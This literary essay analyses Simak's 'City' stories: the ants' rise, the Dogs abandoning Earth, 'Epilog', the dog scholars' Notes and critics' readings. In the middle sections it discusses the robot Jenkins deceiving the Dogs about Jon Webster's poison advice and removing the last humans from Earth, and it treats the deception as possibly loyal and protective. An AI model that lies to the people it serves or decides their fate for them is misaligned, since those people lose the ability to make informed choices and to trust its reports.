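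These robots came from the same human households as Jenkins and found purposes of their own, which makes it harder to excuse his devotion as something built into robots. He could apparently have left, as they did, if he had wanted to stop being a servant. His loyalty may therefore be a choice, which makes it more admirable than mere obedience but also makes him more responsible for what he did out of loyalty.

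The wild robots also show that Jon and Jenkins failed to clear the Earth of human thinking. They use human science and have hands to build with, yet their inventiveness frightened neither Jon nor Jenkins, although a boy with a bow alarmed Jenkins enough that he ended human life on the planet. Jenkins tolerates human intelligence in a machine but not in an animal descended from hunters, perhaps because robots do not eat and have none of the blood hunger he found in the weasel, even though they can copy a gun as easily as a telescope.

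## Why do the dogs give up Earth to the ants?

The ants that take the Earth from the Dogs come from a single hill in the woods near Webster House. In "Census", two experimenters in those hills are separately pushing animals towards civilisation. Bruce Webster is teaching his dogs to talk, and the mutant Joe has given the ants the wheel. More than eleven thousand years later, in "The Simple Way", the descendants of Joe's ants drive the descendants of Bruce's dogs off the planet.

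### Joe's anthill

The farmer Dave Baxter heard about the ants from his grandfather, who claimed to have seen a heated glasshouse over an anthill. Baxter calls his grandfather the biggest liar in seven counties. Two Baxter boys have since found the hill and run away from it. When Grant, the census taker, goes to look, he sees harnessed ants pulling carts along tiny roads. The carts go out empty and return with seeds and pieces of dead insects. Chimneys stick out of the hill, and he concludes from the smoke that the ants are smelting ore.

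Joe thinks that ants built an almost perfect society and then stopped advancing because they spent all their time looking for food. He also thinks hibernation held them back by wiping out their memory every winter, so they started from nothing each spring. He fed them and heated the hill. He also made a couple of carts and left them there. The ants took ten years to work out what the carts were for, but they came up with the chimneys on their own.

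This is weak as biology, since many tropical ants stay active all year and have never built carts. But it gives Joe's ants a memory that lasts from one year to the next, which matters later in the cycle.

Grant supposes that Joe did it out of scientific curiosity or compassion for a lower form of life. Joe says he hadn't thought of curiosity and did it for amusement. The ants stopped amusing him, and he hasn't looked at them for almost fifteen years. He has kept no notes. After pocketing Juwain's papers, he gets up and kicks through the hill ("idly swung his foot" in the text that Astounding printed), knocking down the chimneys and burying the carts.

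Grant pulls his gun. Joe remarks that Grant would be killing him for spoiling the anthill, not for stealing the papers, and Grant half admits it. So a human is the first in the cycle to care what happens to these ants, and for a moment he is ready to kill a man over them.

The glass cover is already broken when Grant arrives, and he thinks the ants no longer seem to need it. They had presumably been using their own fires to get through the winters. In Simak Bibliography's *The Simple Way*, Robert Ewald instead says that Joe breaks the dome and scatters the ants with his foot, which makes it sound as if the kick frees them. In "Census", the kick wrecks a town whose ants were already managing without Joe, and they build another.

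### The building

By the time of "The Simple Way", the ants' building covers a township, normally thirty-six square miles in Simak's Midwest, and is still growing. Homer, the leader of the Dogs, asks the wild robots about it, and one called Andrew tells him the history of men, dogs, Joe and the anthill. At ten thousand years old, Andrew is the oldest witness Homer can find, but he must have been made long after Joe's visit to the hill, so he knows the story only at second hand.

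The ants need workers, so they take the Dogs' robots. They plant tiny devices that look like fleas on the animals, and each device compels the animal's robot to leave and work on the building. The Dogs' society is most vulnerable to this loss, because without robots at the feeding stations the carnivores will go hungry long before the building reaches them.

In comparison, the loss of land is slow. The hill that Joe kicked can't have covered more than a few square feet. Ewald dates the story to about 13,500, when the ants hold thirty-six square miles, so their territory must have doubled roughly every four centuries. At that pace they would need more than eight thousand years to cover the rest of the world's land. They will presumably spread faster with captured robots, but the Dogs' urgent problem is labour, though Simak's characters mostly talk about space.

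### Jon Webster's advice

Jenkins, the Websters' old robot, comes back to help Homer. The humans he took to another world disappeared four thousand years ago, according to Simak Bibliography, so he has had nobody to serve for most of his exile. The only websters left are asleep in Geneva. Jenkins goes there and wakes Jon Webster, who sealed the city so that human thinking would not reach the Dogs.

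Jon recommends that the Dogs poison the ants with bait that acts slowly enough for them to carry it home before they die. Real ant baits work like this, because worker ants pass food to one another, so a few foragers can poison a large part of the nest. Any householder would suggest the same thing, and Jenkins, who kept house for the Websters for generations, might have been expected to know about ant bait without going to Geneva.

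Ewald says that Jenkins has foolishly asked mankind for advice again and that the answer is "Exterminate the brutes!", the words of the ivory trader Kurtz in Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. Ewald concludes that the human race knows only one solution, killing whoever stands in the way.

Jon's reply supports him, but the rest of the cycle doesn't. Tyler Webster let nearly the whole human race go rather than kill one man. When Jon thought human beings were a danger to the Dogs, he shut himself in with the humans and physically harmed no one. He has no general taste for killing, but like most of Simak's readers, he doesn't think it is wrong to kill ants. He went to sleep before the Dogs had finished extending the ban on killing to every animal.

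Jenkins returns and tells the Dogs that the websters had no answer. The Dogs leave for the other worlds.

### What the Dogs never hear

Jenkins believes the Dogs would never accept the poison, but that alone doesn't explain why he lies to them about Jon's advice. If he were certain of this, he could repeat the advice and let them reject it. They would be shocked, and then they would leave, as they do anyway.

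Jenkins may trust the Brotherhood less than he trusts the Dogs. He has read a weasel's mind and knows that some animals keep the peace out of fear. A poison that can destroy a whole nest could be adapted for other victims, and after one use everybody would know that such poisons exist. On this view, Jenkins withholds the advice because it is dangerous in itself.

Jenkins may also be protecting the Websters. The Dogs know about human beings mostly from him, and telling the truth would have meant reporting that the last Webster, after ten thousand years asleep, had proposed a massacre. A loyal servant would probably prefer the Dogs to think that the websters did not know what to do. This seems the better explanation, since it holds even if Jenkins trusts the Dogs completely.

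Either way, the lie changes what the Dogs do. Ewald says they have learned to solve their problems by moving away, but here only Jenkins turns down the poison. The Dogs leave because they believe nobody has a better idea, whereas Tyler knew he could kill Fowler and chose not to. They may well deserve the credit Ewald gives them, since they hardly needed Jon Webster to tell them that ants can die. Joe did a good deal of damage with one foot, and the Dogs could have asked their remaining robots to burn the building down. But the story never shows them weighing a planet against their law and choosing the law, because Jenkins has made the choice for them.

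*City Question 7*, an online book club's discussion, asks whether it makes sense for Jenkins, a robot, to decide the fate of every creature on Earth. One member finds his dilemma "a nice twist" but thinks Simak has gone off on a curious tangent. The ants are less of a tangent than they look, since Simak had left them in the ruins of their hill in 1944 and never said what became of them. Jenkins is the natural one to fetch Jon's advice, because he knew Jon and can find him, but there is much less reason for him to be the only one who hears it. Homer had gone to the wild robots by himself to learn the truth about the building. Jenkins could have told him the advice in private and let him decide what to tell the others, including the raccoons, wolves and squirrels that would also have to move.

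### The price of the ban

Simak supports the ban on killing. Silverberg quotes him as saying he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing", and Jon's bait is a method of mass killing. Sýkora similarly reads the Dogs' departure as obedience to their highest moral rule.

The case against poisoning the ants is stronger because they are more than pests. They have built roads, worked metal and designed machines that can command a robot. They steal labour and take land, but Ewald's account doesn't include any attack on a Dog. Poisoning them would mean wiping out a civilisation for expanding. Few people would defend one human nation doing that to another, and Jon's proposal sounds like a household remedy mainly because the victims are small.

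The objection to the ban on killing is that the ants' building also kills, because it will cover the Earth and bury the grass and everything that lives in it. The Dogs can lead away the animals who talk to them, but they probably could not collect every beetle and earthworm, and whatever they leave behind will die. Under the Canons, the Dogs' law, the Dogs would be at fault for poisoning the ants, but nobody would be at fault for the buried beetles. Many moral philosophers accept a difference between killing and letting die, and the ban could not work without one. But the difference is awkward for the Dogs, who feed the wolves in winter and whose Brotherhood grew out of taking responsibility for what other animals did to one another, not just for their own conduct.

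The Dogs may also have had more than two options. The devices on the animals are machines, so removing one breaks no law. In "Census" the robot Oscar gives the dog Nathaniel a bath and misses "a flea or two", and more thorough bathing might have delayed the ants for a long time. The obstacles to making poison are not convincing either. Ewald says that the Dogs have no chemistry, but somebody in their world runs the vats that grow artificial meat, and the wild robots can build starships. If they could make poison, they could also have made a repellent or a wall.

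Someone could also have tried talking to the ants. The telepathic sense that Jenkins once used on a cobbly might not work on an ant colony, which may have no single mind to read, and Grant had guessed long before that ants and men were too unlike to understand each other. But the ants understood robots well enough to control them, so some communication may have been possible. No ant speaks in the cycle, and Simak gives no hint of how they would have answered if the Dogs had asked them to stop at the river.

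### Somewhere else to go

The Dogs' law forbids killing even to save their home, but it is much easier to obey because they have other worlds to move to. Tyler had no such escape. If the Dogs had also had nowhere to go, they would have had to choose between the ants' lives and their own, a choice Simak doesn't make them face.

Some American states impose a similar duty to retreat, under which a person who can get away in complete safety must do so before using deadly force. By that standard the Dogs behave correctly, and Jon's advice is wrong regardless of how much an ant is worth. But these states generally make an exception for people in their own homes. The Earth is the Dogs' home, and they leave it anyway. Ewald thinks this shows their superiority, because they give up property rights, one of the values that human beings have fought hardest for.

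He might have noticed that human beings also move away throughout the cycle, first from the cities and finally to Jupiter. The Dogs leave for a better reason, to spare the ants, but the family that taught them to talk had the same habit of leaving. The story's title in the book, "The Simple Way", could refer to this habit or to the poison, which Jon seems to regard as the simple solution.

The move is harder than it looks, partly because cobblies live in some of those worlds. An animal that crosses with a device in its fur might also take the ants' trouble with it. And the Dogs lose the place where their kind first learned to speak, which no other world can replace. Simak has Jenkins feel that loss for them, and he stays on at Webster House after they have gone.

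### The kicking foot

Simak returned to Jenkins in "Epilog", more than twenty years after "The Simple Way". The story follows the robot, the only character who didn't leave.

According to Ewald's summary, reprinted in Simak Bibliography, the ants have enclosed the world with their building but have left Webster Hill and five adjoining acres alone. Apart from Jenkins, the only living things are some meadow mice. One day Jenkins goes through a crack in the ants' wall and finds the ants gone. Inside are enormous anthills, each topped with an ornamental cast of a kicking foot.

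Nobody explains how the ants died out, and Jenkins can only speculate. The carts in "Census" suggest that they may have starved. Those ants lived on seeds and other insects, and a building that covered the fields would have shut out the light plants need. The ants would then have run out of food unless they found another source.

No one explains the foot either. It could be a god, a warning or a war memorial, and after so many copies it may have become mere decoration. But Joe's theory of hibernation suggests one meaning for it. He kept the ants awake through the winter so that they could remember, and they remembered his boot. They made no image of the heated glasshouse or the first carts, which did them far more good. The ants inside the hill would hardly have seen warmth and food as gifts from anyone, but the boot came down suddenly and clearly belonged to someone.

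The ants put a cast of a foot on the roof of every new home they built. The real anthill underneath completes the scene, so each cast shows the destruction of the hill it stands on.

This is also the largest monument to human beings anywhere in the cycle. Tyler's decision to spare Fowler left no trace on Earth, except perhaps in the Dogs' law, and Jerome Webster's failure survived as a family shame until the family died out. Joe's kick took a second, and he almost certainly forgot it. It seems unjust that he represents the human race, since he was a mutant who felt no loyalty to it. But the ants could not have known that he differed from other people, and the difference may not have mattered much here, since ordinary people kick over anthills too.

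It might also explain why the ants left the five acres alone. Ants that had put a kicking foot on every roof may well have thought it wise to keep away from the last house a human had lived in. This is a guess, and their reason may be one that would make no sense to a robot.

### An empty planet

At the end of "The Simple Way," the Dogs have given up Earth to the ants. By "Epilog," it belongs to nobody, except perhaps the mice. The ants have lost it, though nobody killed them, and the Dogs are not there to take it back.

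Because the Dogs gave up Earth, the ants had a long time there before they disappeared, and generations lived in those hills that would have been lost if Jon's bait had worked. A critic of the ban could argue that the Dogs still gave up their planet for nothing, since the ants disappeared anyway. But everyone's descendants die out eventually in these stories, and if that made it pointless to spare the ants, it would also have been pointless to spare the rabbits.

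Jenkins decided for everyone when he hid the poison to keep the Dogs' world innocent. He was the only one who stayed, and he had to live for thousands of years beside the ants' building, which he had chosen not to stop.

Then a starship lands, and Andrew gets out. The robots who once lived wild in the woods have done well among the stars, and they want Jenkins to join them and be of service again. Andrew knows this will appeal to Jenkins, who has looked after Websters, then Dogs, then the exiles in another world, and for a long time has had only a house and some mice. Ewald thinks he has become almost human by this stage, and Jenkins's last regret is that "a robot cannot weep".

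Silverberg says that "Epilog" resolves much that the original stories left unsaid. It settles what happened to the ants and gives Jenkins somewhere to go. It also makes the robots the only heirs whose future Simak follows beyond the Earth. They have human tools and habits of thought, have outlasted the ants, and have never needed to hold the planet to do their work. Jenkins goes with them, but he can't forget the house or say goodbye to it.

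## What do the dog scholars' notes do to the story?

The Dogs evidently take their stories with them when they leave the Earth to the ants. In the Preface and Notes of the 1952 book, a dog editor presents the tales to other dogs and says that human beings probably never existed.

### What the pups ask

In the "Editor's Preface", families of Dogs tell the tales at the hearth "when the fires burn high and the wind is from the north". Afterwards the pups ask what Man is, what a city is and what a war is. Storytellers often reply that it is only a story and that there are no such things as men or cities. The editor accepts this as an answer for pups, but believes even simple tales must have some truth in them.

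The scene fulfils the promise that Nathaniel made to Grant in "Census", the third tale. The dogs still tell their pups, but they no longer know why, even though any dog can read about the promise in that tale.

In *Ciudad*, the Spanish edition of the book, the editor sets out several theories about Man. The editor thinks early dogs imagined him as a god to call on in trouble. Other dogs think he was a visitor from another land or dimension who stayed for a time, helped them and went home. A few believe that men and dogs built a culture together and then parted. The last theory is nearly right, and the second has some basis, since in the stories most people leave for another planet and Jenkins takes others to a parallel world.

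The tales' reverence for Man troubles the editor most. It seems deeper than the respect storytellers show a tribal god, and the editor feels, almost by instinct, that it must come from some forgotten belief or rite. A human reader can explain it more simply as the love dogs had for people.

Dogs have also recently found fragments of a long work with the same title as one of the eight tales, and some of them take this as proof that Man wrote part of the legend. The editor replies that the fragments are weak evidence until somebody proves that Man existed, which makes it hard to see what evidence could ever count. The reviewer Alan Brown (2019) indicates that the shared title is "Aesop". The Dogs have apparently dug up a copy of Aesop's fables, which would not seem odd to a society of talking animals.

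### Bounce, Rover and Tige

The Note on the first tale introduces three scholars whose names would suit pets. They disagree about "City", the story of the emptying suburb.

Bounce, who has spent his life studying the tales, thinks the reasons "City" gives for the existence of cities are an ingenious attempt to justify an impossible idea. Rover suspects that the tale is an ancient satire whose point nobody can now see. He also argues that it is almost pure myth, so readers can't take any event in it as fact. Tige, nearly alone, believes the tales are based on history and that "City" describes the collapse of human culture.

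The Dogs' economists and sociologists side with Bounce. They say that no creature with a nervous system good enough to create a civilisation could live in a space as small as a city. The attempt would cause a general neurosis, which would soon destroy the civilisation that had built the city. In fact, 746 million people lived in cities in 1950, according to Sýkora.

This is funny because the argument is so reasonable. Many of Simak's readers in New York must have felt that the city was bad for their nerves. But the Dogs also have the second tale, in which the surgeon Jerome Webster panics at a spaceport because his family has lived for generations in solitude on a spacious estate. The experts blame crowding for such breakdowns, so by their theory he should have been exceptionally sane.

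Tige is right that humans existed, but his reasoning is poor. He can't believe that people who saw a great machine civilisation fall would have told the story so briefly, so he supposes that "City" is a scrap of an enormous epic, and probably one of the less important scraps. Simak wrote it as a magazine story, and the people in it would not have thought of writing an epic. If civilisation is falling, Gramp Stevens sees it in the departure of his neighbours. The last of them, his friend Mark Bailey, comes over to say that he can't play their usual game because his family is moving to a few acres near a lake, and the two old men shake hands awkwardly.

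The editor dislikes the first tale, which seems to lack the fine feeling and high ideals of the others. Simak may have been making fun of himself here, since readers of *Astounding* had ranked "City" only fourth.

The Note also has a short glossary, which defines children as Man's pups and both women and wives as his females. The editor thinks "women" and "wives" may once have differed slightly in meaning but tells readers to treat them as synonyms. This is a good joke about scholars who know a people only from a few texts. It also exposes a weakness in those texts, because most of the women in them are wives. Miss Stanley, who operates the converter in "Desertion", is an exception that the editor should have noticed.

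### Whose savagery?

The editor finds killing and war the hardest ideas to accept. The Note defines killing as a process, usually violent, by which one living thing destroys another, and war as mass killing on an inconceivable scale. Rover argues that such ideas could not have come from a culture like his own, so the tales must be older than most scholars suppose and date from a savage age that left no records.

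Rover doesn't seem to notice that if Man is a myth and dogs made up the tales, then the savages must have been dogs. By refusing to believe in human beings, the scholars make their own ancestors the inventors of war, while Tige's theory, which they reject as eccentric, would clear those ancestors.

Simak's dogs aren't blameless, since Nathaniel suggested that Grant shoot a squirrel. But they never fought a war, and Rover's mistake in finding war incredible does him credit, even if it makes a reader smile.

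### Robots, stars and cobblies

In the Note on the second tale, the scholars defend their belief that dogs invented robots. To the objection that no living dog could build one, they answer that no dog needs to, because robots now build one another. But Tige insists that robots came from Man. He regards Jenkins as the real hero of the legend, a machine through which human thought kept guiding the Dogs after people had gone. Bounce thinks this is too romantic to be true.

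Tige's account is close to what happens in "Hobbies" and "Aesop". Jenkins did bring up the Dogs, and he had learned to think in a human house. Tige is the only scholar who works this out, but he can't prove it, partly because Jenkins never told the Dogs what he remembered.

The scholars are equally sure that nobody can travel through space. Kelly notes in Black Gate that the Dogs dismiss the idea as fantasy because everyone knows the stars are lights hanging in the sky. Bounce suggests that an ancient storyteller got the idea of other planets by altering the worlds of the cobblies, creatures that dogs have always been able to sense.

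In their notes, the Dogs don't believe in the stars, which every human reader knows are real, but take for granted the cobblies' worlds, which every human reader thinks impossible. Both are real within the stories. The Dogs trust what they can hear at night, whereas people rely on what they can see through a telescope.

Bruce Webster hoped a second intelligent species would catch this kind of error. The scholars of the Notes have no other species to tell them that the stars are suns. Jon Webster, who sealed up Geneva, and Jenkins, who took away the remaining humans, protected the Dogs from human influence, but this also left the Dogs ignorant of such facts.

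### Biblical critics, Homer and the campfire

The dog scholars remind Brown of historians of the Bible, who compare its stories with other records to separate fact from legend or parable. In the nineteenth century, Julius Wellhausen and other German critics used contradictions, repetitions and differences of vocabulary to divide the first five books of the Bible among several earlier sources. Simak's editor similarly notices that the tales are full of words and ideas that mean nothing to dogs, and admits that part of the legend may come from somebody else.

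Some biblical scholars also argue that a community is unlikely to invent details that embarrass it or conflict with its beliefs. By that rule Tige has a strong case, because dogs who can't conceive of war are unlikely to have made it up, and their pride in their own culture makes them unlikely to have invented a master to revere. All the scholars can see this evidence, but most explain it away because they have already decided that Man could not have existed.

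The dog scholars are sometimes right to be suspicious. According to Brown, they tend to doubt the eighth tale, partly because it feels different from the rest. Simak published it more than three years after the seventh, in a different magazine, so they have noticed a real break in the series.

The study of Homer is also a good comparison. The Greek epics, like the Dogs' legend, grew out of oral storytelling, and many nineteenth-century scholars thought the Trojan War was a fable. In the 1870s, Heinrich Schliemann dug at Hisarlik, in what is now Turkey, and found the ruins of a city that most archaeologists now accept as Troy. Simak titled one tale "Aesop" and named the leader of the Dogs in another Homer, after two ancient authors whose existence nobody can prove.

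Tige, however, is unlikely to find physical proof of Man. If the eighth tale is true, the Dogs moved to another world and left the ruins of the cities behind. The editor rests the case against Man's existence largely on the lack of positive proof, but a dog who took that tale seriously would not expect to find much.

Coats's *City* compares the book to an ethnographer's collection, which suits the Preface, though ethnographers usually record other people's stories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes it as a club story, in which someone tells a tale to a circle of listeners. The listeners often doubt the teller, who at least claims to know what happened. Asimov used a witness of this kind in *I, Robot*, where the robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells a reporter about cases she remembers. The listeners in *City* also doubt the stories, but no witness is left to vouch for them.

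### "City" with and without its Note

The first City story, published in *Astounding* in May 1944, opens with an old man being pestered by an automatic lawnmower. It is a comedy about the near future, with a serious point about people whose skills nobody needs any more. It ends well, with Webster getting a job and the squatters keeping their homes, and nothing in it implies that the human race is finished.

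A reader of the 1952 book reaches the same lawn scene having learned from the notes that war is mass killing, that experts consider cities impossible and that the grammar of "men" once needed explaining. Without any change to Simak's lines, Gramp's memories of children playing in the street and neighbours talking over their lawnmowers now belong to a vanished species, and his feeling that he has outlived his time applies to more people than he knows. Even the happy ending reads differently, because the museum that Adams plans for the old suburb will disappear so completely that scholars deny suburbs existed.

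The notes also change "Desertion". On its own, the story is about a man and his dog, and its closing words give them an equal share in the discovery. In the book, a dog editor recommends it to other dogs as "probably" the "most rewarding of the eight", in words Sýkora quotes. Simak wrote the story in the 1940s for human readers, who would take it for granted that being a dog was a limitation. The Dogs of the Notes have no reason to think so. They might stop at Towser's remark that the people in the dome would turn him "back into a dog", and might well ask what was wrong with being one.

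The dog scholars' notes also take some of the suspense out of "Paradise", which depends on whether Tyler Webster will kill Fowler to keep humanity on Earth. Anyone who has read the Preface knows that humanity will disappear, so the only question left is how.

Ower points out that the dog editor condemns human brutality directly, as Jenkins and Jon Webster do, and that Simak added the editor's introductions in 1952. Jenkins and Jon had already made their judgements in the magazine stories, so the Notes make the cycle's existing misanthropy more prominent and put it at the front. Magazine readers didn't learn of Jon's low opinion of mankind until 1946. Readers of the book start from the point of view of the dogs, who find war unthinkable, and then in the first tale reach the passages about atomic war that Simak also added for the book.

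### A tale that the Dogs shouldn't have

The notes also create a puzzle in the plot. In "The Simple Way", Jenkins hides Jon Webster's advice about the ants from the Dogs, yet the Dogs who write the notes have the whole story, including the advice and Jenkins's lie.

In the magazine this was no problem, because an ordinary narrator told the story. But if the story is a legend that dogs handed down, somebody must have told the dogs what happened. Jenkins might have confessed to them before they left, but then his lie would have been pointless. A later storyteller might have guessed what Jon said, in which case the scholars are right to doubt the tale. Or Simak may not have thought about it when he wrote the new material.

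However the story reached the Dogs, it does Jenkins no harm. They can read that he deceived their ancestors and that the last Webster recommended a massacre, but almost all of them think the story is fiction.

### An ideal without a memory

By the time of the Notes, the Dogs live by a rule that Tyler Webster would have recognised, though most of their scholars deny that anyone like him ever existed. People keep customs long after they have forgotten who began them, so the Dogs can hold a human ideal, or one like it, even if their history includes no humans.

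The dogs, however, have lost the reasons for refusing to kill. Tyler refused even though he believed that killing would save everything he cared about, and he knew what wars had done to people. The editor has to define a war for readers who can't imagine one. Black Gate's Vredenburgh finds hope in this and looks forward to a world in which labour camps and genocide "can't even be understood", which is a greater success than only finding murder wrong.

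It may also be a less secure one, since people who can't understand a danger are poorly prepared to notice it. The tales are the only warning the Dogs have, and their tellers assure the pups that they aren't real. Even the editor, who wants to find truth in them, ends the Preface by advising ordinary readers not to take them too seriously, because that leads to confusion and perhaps madness.

A change in the Dogs' speech also supports Tige. In "Aesop" the Dogs have forgotten the word "man" and call every human a webster. The scholars of the Notes use "Man" again, but have to work out its plural. They probably recovered the word from the tales, which suggests that the tales preserve something older than the Dogs' everyday language.

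### Looking back from after humanity

Simak's device has become more common since 1952. According to Sýkora, the critic Gerry Canavan calls it "retrospective Anthropocene futurity", meaning fiction that looks back on the Anthropocene after it has ended. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has changed the whole planet. Canavan groups *City* with H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) and Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985), in which the descendants of a few people on an island have evolved into small-brained animals rather like sea lions.

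*Galápagos*, *The Time Machine* and *City* all let readers see their own world as somebody else's distant past, but their narrators know different things about it. Vonnegut's narrator is a ghost who has watched for a million years and remembers everything, so readers learn what a later age thinks of them. Wells's Traveller comes home and tells his friends after dinner what he saw, so his story looks forward from Victorian London. Simak goes further than the others, because his editor has never seen a human being and doesn't believe such creatures were possible.

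Feyel (2016), in *Présent rétrospectif et détour post-humain chez Clifford Simak et Michel Houellebecq*, compares *City* with *The Possibility of an Island* (2005), a novel by Michel Houellebecq, a French admirer of Simak. In the novel, a comedian named Daniel writes his life story, and his clones comment on it some two thousand years later. Feyel notes that in both books a voice from after human extinction portrays the present. She concludes that Simak seems the more antihumanist of the two, meaning he is less inclined to give human beings a special place or value.

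This may surprise readers who know Houellebecq for his bleakness and Simak for his kindness, but the commentators in the two books give her some support. Houellebecq's clones, copies of Daniel, live alone and feel very little. One finally leaves his safe compound to look for something more, so the novel still shows some longing for the human life it treats with contempt. Simak's Dogs have families, firesides and arguments, and they live well without us.

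The Notes also contain evidence on the other side. Simak makes the successors wrong about almost everything that matters in the tales, and gives them a reverence for Man that they can't explain. He also lets Tige be right, which an author with no regard for human beings would be unlikely to do.

### Miller's objection

P. Schuyler Miller, who reviewed the book for *Astounding* in January 1953, thought it one of the best science fiction books of the previous year but found the new Notes linking the stories inferior to the stories themselves. This is hard to deny when the Notes are taken one at a time. They have no plot, the scholars, who have pets' names, can't hold a reader's interest as Fowler or Jenkins does, and the joke of the baffled expert is much the same each time. Kirkus Reviews (1952) called the Notes "explanatory" prologues, although much of what the scholars explain is wrong.

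Later readers have often liked the Notes better. Brown has read many books made from linked stories and calls this frame his favourite by a wide margin. Kelly considers it the most striking aspect of the book. Some of the difference may come from the order in which people read. A reviewer for *Astounding* in 1953 could easily have known seven of the stories for years, so he would have judged the Notes as the main new writing in the book. Most people since then have read the Preface first, so they have always known while reading the stories that dogs would one day tell them.

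Simak's publisher wanted something to make eight stories look like a novel. Simak could have met that request with a few paragraphs saying that a thousand years had passed, but he invented dog scholars who find "City" the hardest tale to believe, although it is the only one set within the lifetime of people who bought the book.

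## What did Simak say he meant, and how have critics read him?

Simak, who died in 1988, explained several times what he meant by the City stories, but his explanations do not quite agree.

### Simak's own accounts

Simak's best-known statement of what he meant appears in Silverberg's 1995 introduction. He says he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". He also calls it a sort of wish fulfilment, the creation of a world he thought there ought to be, and admits to nostalgia for a world that would never return. He wanted his dogs and robots to be "the kind of people" whose company he would enjoy, and insists that they could not be human, "because people were not that kind of folks".

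Silverberg dates Simak's remark about mass killing only to "many years afterward" and names no source. The same introduction also quotes Simak on his boyhood at the end of the pioneer days. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Clifford D. Simak & Pierre Boulle* (2022), by the French essayist Renaud Garcia, traces that quotation to an interview with Sam Moskowitz, a historian of science fiction. Moskowitz included a chapter on Simak in *Seekers of Tomorrow* (1966), so the remark about mass killing may well come from there too. It could also come from the interview in Muriel Becker's bibliography of Simak (1980). The date is a guess until somebody finds the words in one of these books.

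Author Wars' *City* records Simak's foreword as new to the 1976 Ace paperback. Garcia quotes two passages from it in French translation. In the first, Simak recalls that the atomic bomb's destructive power struck him less than its proof that man, in his madness for power, would stop at nothing. Terrible as the war had been, he had still hoped that some compromise in future centuries would make peace possible. After the bomb, he gave up that hope.

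In the second passage Simak denies that he wrote *City* as a protest, and asks what good a protest would have done. He wanted to set an imaginary world against the violence of the real one, and perhaps to find refuge there with other disappointed people. He adds that some readers have called the stories a condemnation of humanity. He may not have seen them that way at the time, but he now agrees, and thinks the condemnation was and still is justified.

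Sharp (2023) gives the harshest version in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, reporting that Simak told an interviewer he couldn't bear a future dominated by human beings. Sharp is paraphrasing and doesn't identify the interview.

### What a recollection can settle

Simak's two statements about protest contradict each other less than they seem to. In 1976 he may have meant only that he didn't expect to change anybody's mind, and a man can write in anger at a war without expecting that. In both statements he describes inventing a better world because he could not bear the real one.

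The publication dates also fit poorly with Simak's account. Four of the eight stories came out in 1944, before the bombing of Hiroshima, and none of those four contains the gentle world that Simak says he wanted to create. Their only talking dog, Nathaniel, wants to hunt squirrels. The peaceful animals first appear in "Hobbies", published at the end of 1946.

The stories don't become consistently darker after August 1945, though we would expect them to if Simak lost hope then. In "Paradise", the first to appear after Hiroshima, people have gone more than a thousand years without settling anything by killing. That is very close to the peaceful future Simak remembered losing faith in. Perhaps he wrote the story before the bomb fell, or lost hope more slowly than he later thought. "Aesop", from December 1947, fits the foreword far better. In the passage Garcia quotes, Jenkins decides that he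 has wasted his time because, whatever anyone does, a man will end up reinventing the bow and arrow.

"Wish fulfilment" is also an odd name for what happens to the Dogs, since most people who imagine a refuge let it survive. Simak gave the Dogs' world to the ants almost as soon as he had finished creating it, and in "Epilog" he killed off the ants as well.

His remark that people "were not that kind of folks" doesn't describe his own characters very well either. Dave Baxter invites a stranger to dinner within minutes, Tyler Webster lets his whole species leave rather than commit a murder, and Peter admits to killing a robin when he could have run away. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Simak became the field's leading spokesman for rural Midwestern values, above all "good neighbourliness". He could easily imagine kind people, but he seems to have doubted that there would ever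 be enough of them, or that they would be in charge.

Literary theorists were arguing about statements like these while Simak was writing the series. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley held that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging the work. E. D. Hirsch replied in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author meant by it. He distinguished this meaning from the text's significance, which is its relation to anything else, including the author's later opinions. On his view, the 1976 foreword counts against the misanthropic reading as much as for it, because Simak agrees with the verdict but also says that he may not have intended one.

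The foreword is good evidence of what troubled Simak and of how he read his own book at seventy-two, but much weaker evidence of what he had in mind in 1943, when he finished a story about a man and a dog on Jupiter.

### "Desertion" and the Holocaust

Fletcher Vredenburgh, the Black Gate reviewer, writes that, according to an essay by Silverberg, Simak wrote "Desertion" in 1943 in direct response to reports from Europe about the Holocaust. Silverberg's 1995 introduction doesn't mention the Holocaust. A commenter on the review pointed out that Silverberg's collection *Reflections and Refractions* has an essay on *City*, which might be the one Vredenburgh remembered, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

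It is at least possible. In December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of Europe's Jews, and Simak sent the story to Campbell the following July. He was then editing news reports on the copy desk of the *Minneapolis Star*, so he probably knew more about the war than most Americans did.

The text gives the claim little support. Nobody in "Desertion" persecutes or kills anyone, and the five missing men turn out to be alive and happy. A commander who keeps sending out young volunteers and loses every one of them might well remind a reader of the war in 1944, but more of its battles than its death camps. Even if Simak wrote the story after reading such reports, he turned away from them completely and imagined a place where a man could gladly stop being human.

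### The first reviewers

Reviewers in 1952 don't seem to have found the book hateful. The Kirkus Reviews critic thought the writing and "a sustained philosophical theme" put it above the usual science fiction, but wrongly said that the ants annihilate the Dogs, who in fact leave.

The *City* entry in the Gnome Press bibliography includes extracts from two other reviews. In the *New York Times Book Review*, Basil Davenport found each story satisfying and said that together they had "a good deal more depth than most science fiction". August Derleth, in the *Madison Capital Times*, thought *City* should rank among the decade's best works in its field. Derleth had grown up on the Wisconsin River upstream from the Simak farm and wrote many books about the region. Damon Knight ended his review with the advice "Burn the jacket." P. Schuyler Miller, in *Astounding*, preferred the stories to the Notes.

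In these short extracts, the reviewers admire the idea and the prose and don't complain that Simak gets rid of the human race, though the full reviews may have said more about human beings. Someone had certainly called the book a condemnation by 1976, because Simak was answering that charge.

### An author who lost patience

Silverberg knew Simak as a kind man with twinkling eyes, and wrote his introduction to correct the idea that the fiction was equally cosy. He compares Simak with the poet Robert Frost, whose admirers took him for a cheerful countryman and missed the "cold, clear-eyed vision" under his rural scenes. He sees the same bleakness in *City*, which he calls "the quiet cry of someone who has lost patience with his own species".

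He cites the Websters, who make one disastrous decision after another until humans have lost their history, culture and planet. He could also have cited Jon Webster, who thinks human thought would taint the Dogs, and Jenkins, who removes the people. Simak never makes either of them look foolish for their low opinion of mankind, and in 1976 he more or less shared it.

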